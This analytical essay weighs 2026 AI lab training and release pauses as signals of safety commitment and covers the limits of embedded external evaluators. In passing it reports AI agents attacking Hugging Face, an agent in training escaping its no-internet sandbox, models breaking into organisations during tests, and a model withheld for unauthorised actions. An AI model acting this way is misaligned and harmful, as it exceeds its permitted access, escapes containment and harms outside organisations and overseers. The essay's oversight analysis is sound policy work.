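Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,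 welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

OpenAI's agreements would be of limited use in checking a pause. Someone who studies one training run may learn nothing about another, and none of the four assignments covers the company's total use of compute. METR is better placed to check a pause at Anthropic, provided that Anthropic's own risk teams can see every training job. The ban on information about model architecture could still make it hard to tell whether a permitted experiment was the start of a stronger model.

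By 23 November, METR's list of publications included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing METR described as an embedded assessment of either company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This would help readers tell whether Apollo had found no breach or had been unable to check for one.

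The evaluators have no power to stop anything, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. Their findings can deter a breach only if a rival or regulator learns of the breach in time to respond, and a report published after a four-month assignment could be too late. Companies may also be free to leave. A reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise, notes that METR acknowledged companies could drop out silently at any time. An evaluator checking a pause could publish a short monthly statement confirming that it still had full access, so that a missing statement would be a warning.

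### The danger of exposing secrets

Companies object that inspections could reveal their methods to rivals. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because the details a company most wants to protect may also be relevant to how dangerous its model is. METR, which now works inside both companies, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

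Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that inspections use, so it leaves out what a country or company might lose through leaks. If that risk raised the cost by about three quarters, the baseline agreement could not begin. Leaked research could also help the follower catch up faster, leaving the leader less time to respond.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need confidentiality too, for example to stop developers from seeing test questions in advance. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to a model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. An agreement can set each of these according to the question the evaluator has to answer.

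Checking a pause in training requires less sensitive information than judging whether a model is safe. An inspector needs to know how many chips are running, what jobs they are running and how large those jobs are, but seldom needs the details of a training method. Rivals need even less, since the inspector can tell them whether the pause is holding without showing them the records. Checking a pause in internal use is more intrusive, because the records that show which model did the research also show what the research was about.

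## Judging the pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some of their work in 2026 and gave safety as a reason. Outsiders could rarely inspect what had stopped, so they had to judge each company's commitment to safety by its decision to hold back. A costly act shows commitment only if a developer without that commitment would not have found the act worthwhile.

### What a costly act can reveal

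Suppose being believed is worth 5 to a developer, perhaps because regulators would trust it more. A committed developer gives up 3 by pausing, and an uncommitted one gives up 7. As in the earlier example of moving engineers, the committed developer gives up less because it wanted much of the safety work anyway. It comes out 2 ahead by pausing, while the uncommitted developer would end up 2 behind, so only the committed one pauses. If both gave up only 3, both would come out 2 ahead, and an observer couldn't tell from a pause whether a developer was committed.

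A pause can also be uninformative even when the costs differ. It may give an uncommitted developer other benefits, such as time to repair a fault that could lead to lawsuits. Being believed may also be worth more at certain times, such as just before a company sells shares.

| Situation | Committed developer's gain from pausing | Uncommitted developer's gain | What a pause reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
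| Costs of 3 and 7, being believed worth 5 | 2 | −2 | The developer is committed |
| Costs of 3 and 3, being believed worth 5 | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Costs of 3 and 7, being believed worth 5, other benefits worth 3 | 5 | 1 | Nothing |
| Costs of 3 and 7, being believed worth 8 | 5 | 1 | Nothing |

Outsiders don't know these values, so most real pauses are some evidence of commitment but not proof. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is committed, and that a committed developer would certainly pause. If nine in ten uncommitted developers would also have paused after a serious accident, seeing the pause raises that chance to only 53 percent. If there was no accident and only three in ten would have paused, it rises to 77 percent.

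### The record

Accidents preceded most of the pauses. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported that models being tested took actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | What continued | Who checked | Terms for resuming | What rivals did |
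|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on another company; signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI | New security standards, one workload at a time | Anthropic saw no need to pause its own best models |
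| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | About a week, until 1 October | An agent in training reached the internet | Work on less capable models | OpenAI | No live internet access during training | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same week |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | From 28 September; still held on 18 November | Unauthorised behaviour | Use of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own safety standards | Google released four Gemini 4 models |
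| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models' intrusions during tests | Other training | Anthropic | Unclear | OpenAI paused some training |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Meta | Unclear | Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | A decision to raise its standards | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | OpenAI called for shared standards |
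| Anthropic's new waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days | Concern about AI that builds its successors | Safety, alignment and security research | Anthropic | The end of the 14 days | OpenAI proposed limits on capability |

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as background the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and the early evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the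 company had never before paused development over safety.

An uncommitted developer would probably have paused too, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company from its research systems, and more training risked another attack until OpenAI closed that route. The evidence about Astra is more informative because OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached critical capability, the level at which its framework required safeguards during development. However, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, so it is harder to say which promise it was keeping.

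OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The hold on that run probably affected a later model, since Astra could hardly have gone from its main training run to customers in six days. An AFP report, carried in The Straits Times as *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, instead described the delayed run as the one that would produce Astra. If the hold did affect a later model, it cost OpenAI little immediate revenue.

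Among the safeguards, monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it covered, and the move to more secure systems caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security.

The September pause followed a smaller accident. OpenAI was training an agent in an environment that should have had no internet access, but the agent got online and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

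A less careful developer might have stopped only the affected run and closed the gap, so the breadth of this pause is some evidence of caution. Altman had also tied his hands a little, in Fearon's terms, by writing earlier that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Carrying on after that statement would have been embarrassing for OpenAI.

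OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It announced this in a blog post on 23 October. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on this announcement, would have kept waiting for about three weeks while OpenAI trained.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages instead. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what those safeguards would be. A lasting restriction can be better evidence of commitment than a short pause, because the company has to keep accepting its drawbacks after public attention fades. But OpenAI said that neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet, which suggests that the restriction hinders it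 fairly little.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI had planned to release it. The company halted the rollout on 28 September over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

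Withholding a model gives up revenue more directly than delaying a training run. However, GPT-6.1 Astra had taken unauthorised actions, which few businesses want from an agent. Even a developer with no commitment to safety might have withheld it to avoid complaints and lawsuits. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. The decision would be stronger evidence of commitment if OpenAI had also stopped its own staff from using the model, since a model withheld only from customers can still speed up research.

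### Anthropic's and Meta's delays

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had reported that its models broke into three organisations during tests. The suspension is weak evidence of a commitment to safety, because a developer without one would also have wanted to stop the activities most likely to cause another break-in.

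Outsiders can learn even less from Meta's delay. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The delay was a convenient example for someone arguing that companies can manage the risks themselves. Without knowing what triggered it or how long it lasted, outsiders cannot distinguish it from an ordinary product delay.

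Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November is more interesting because it reported no accident that prompted the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their models are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

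If the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between 12 and 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over China. The actual loss is probably less, because smaller-scale research continued.

Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, any developer would have lost almost nothing by the same delay.

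The best evidence against this is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it may have had other profitable uses for the chips during those weeks.

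Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. That objection may be too strong, since METR has had broad access inside the company since October. If METR confirmed both dates, readers would not have to rely on Anthropic's account.

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capability research is a smaller sacrifice. If the company finished a new model every three months, its capability researchers would lack the newest one about 15 percent of the time, and they could use its predecessor meanwhile. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt as safety research.

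In November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it already had new products to sell.

An earlier delay may be better evidence of what Anthropic is willing to give up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic had delayed mainly to convince others of its commitment to safety, it would have had little reason to wait months before mentioning the lost lead. However, some government agencies had begun deploying Mythos by the spring, so Anthropic had not withheld it from everyone.

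Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

### How rivals and customers responded

OpenAI's August pause did not lead its rivals to announce matching ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need one if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic disclosed its own suspensions at the end of the month, but its accidents in testing explain them better than OpenAI's example does.

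In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could slow down, perhaps together with other laboratories, though some of them might refuse. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported this and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Amodei then published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let in outside evaluators, but neither promised to stop if the other did.

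Google kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 models from mid-October onwards, according to Freedom Bunker. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. Google says Neon ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow this process.

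Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's essay, so it was not a response to it. Google must also have trained the model earlier, so the release doesn't show whether it is training at full speed now. Google may also have been catching up. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again by August. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, a company that is behind should race until it catches up, so Google's conduct only becomes a test after that.

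OpenAI responded to the November delay the same day with its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to UA.News, OpenAI wants common safety standards because a cautious company would otherwise lose out to rivals that ignore the risks. That fear is reasonable, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

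There is no good evidence yet that customers switched providers because of any of these pauses. The delay in pretraining did not change the products Anthropic was selling, and a model whose training starts in January would not reach customers until later in 2027, so any loss of customers would probably appear well after the announcement. In September, soon after its August pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

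### What Anthropic's share price can reveal

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not necessarily mean that investors approved of the delay, because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

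The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up about 7 percent in the morning, so more than half of the day's rise came later. But some investors may have bought early because they expected the index funds to follow, and others may have needed time to read the essay, so we cannot separate these effects using the price alone.

Investors had also known since the prospectus came out about a delay of more than a month. The essay added the January date, the 14-day wait, the pause in general release and Amodei's proposals for legislation.

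The share price would be a poor measure of the delay's cost even without the index change. By the earlier estimate, a three-month release pause would cost Anthropic about $7.6 billion in revenue. If six weeks cost half as much, the loss would be about 0.25 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The shares moved more than 60 times that much in one day.

If investors did reward Anthropic for the delay, the announcement would be weaker evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted company that expected the same reward would also have made it. The strength of the evidence depends on what Anthropic expected when it chose to delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, but companies have legal reasons to include such warnings.

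### Other reasons to pause

Accidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, but they do not rule out a commitment to safety. A source told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face had led AI laboratories to think differently about scaling safely. A company can learn from an accident that the danger is greater than it thought, and then pause because it cares about safety. An observer can distinguish this from damage control by checking whether the company's new precautions go beyond repairing the fault. OpenAI's precautions do, because it now requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and it says its new requirements slow the release of models. However, OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these requirements.

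Staff also pressured the companies. By September, several safety researchers had resigned, and many other employees had signed the open letter on pacing. A company that cares only about profit might accept a short pause to avoid losing valuable researchers. Its employees would then be enforcing its safety promises, which could be useful as long as they can see what the company is doing.

Legal exposure is a plausible reason for the August pauses. OpenAI announced its slowdown as Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening Senate action, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). A company worried about lawsuits would stop the work that had harmed outsiders and resume once it had fixed the fault, which is much of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in August. Legal exposure explains Anthropic's November delay less well, because protecting model weights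 from theft does little to reduce the company's liability for break-ins its models had already committed.

Companies might also slow down to discourage stricter laws. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a voluntary pause could put off legislation such as Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. A company with that motive would present its restraint as a substitute for regulation. Zuckerberg's remarks come closest to doing this. Amodei wants compulsory rules that would leave companies open to lawsuits, though those rules would be much milder than a ban.

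The cost of new models is another possible reason for pausing. EconoTimes argues that a pause would let overstretched companies focus on profits and could hide a plateau in performance. Siegler mentions the suspicion that the companies wanted to control spending before selling shares, or had run out of computing capacity. OpenAI's freeze on new subscriptions in September supports the suspicion about capacity, because chips released from training could have served paying customers.

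Other facts fit this reading less well. OpenAI added expensive monitoring and used what Business Standard called a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents look for weaknesses in its training systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Each company's records of computing use would be the best test. If a company moved chips from training to safety work, it gave up something that a company trying to save money would have kept.

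Amodei openly used the delay to support his case for rules that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. He described the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress is seated. However, in October, before the congressional elections, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in a document written for investors. The hope of influencing Congress therefore explains the publicity better than the original decision.

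A developer that asks for binding rules may also be committed to safety. If it wants to pause but fears losing its lead, it has a good reason to ask for a law that holds back everyone. An uncommitted leader might want the same law to protect its position. The committed developer would be more likely to support a rule that slowed the leader most, such as a strict capability threshold, and to keep its own restrictions if Congress did nothing.

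In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the November announcement a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants an early pause in AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious. A six-week delay by one company would do little to convince a Chinese official of that, especially while Google keeps releasing new models.

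Anthropic's decision in January should reveal more than its announcement in November. Starting training on schedule would fit every explanation for the delay, unless an outsider such as METR confirms that the company has met its new standard. If Anthropic extends the delay without a new accident or a chip shortage, it would give up more of its lead after the publicity had passed. A company that wanted only attention, or a hearing in Congress, would have little reason to do that.
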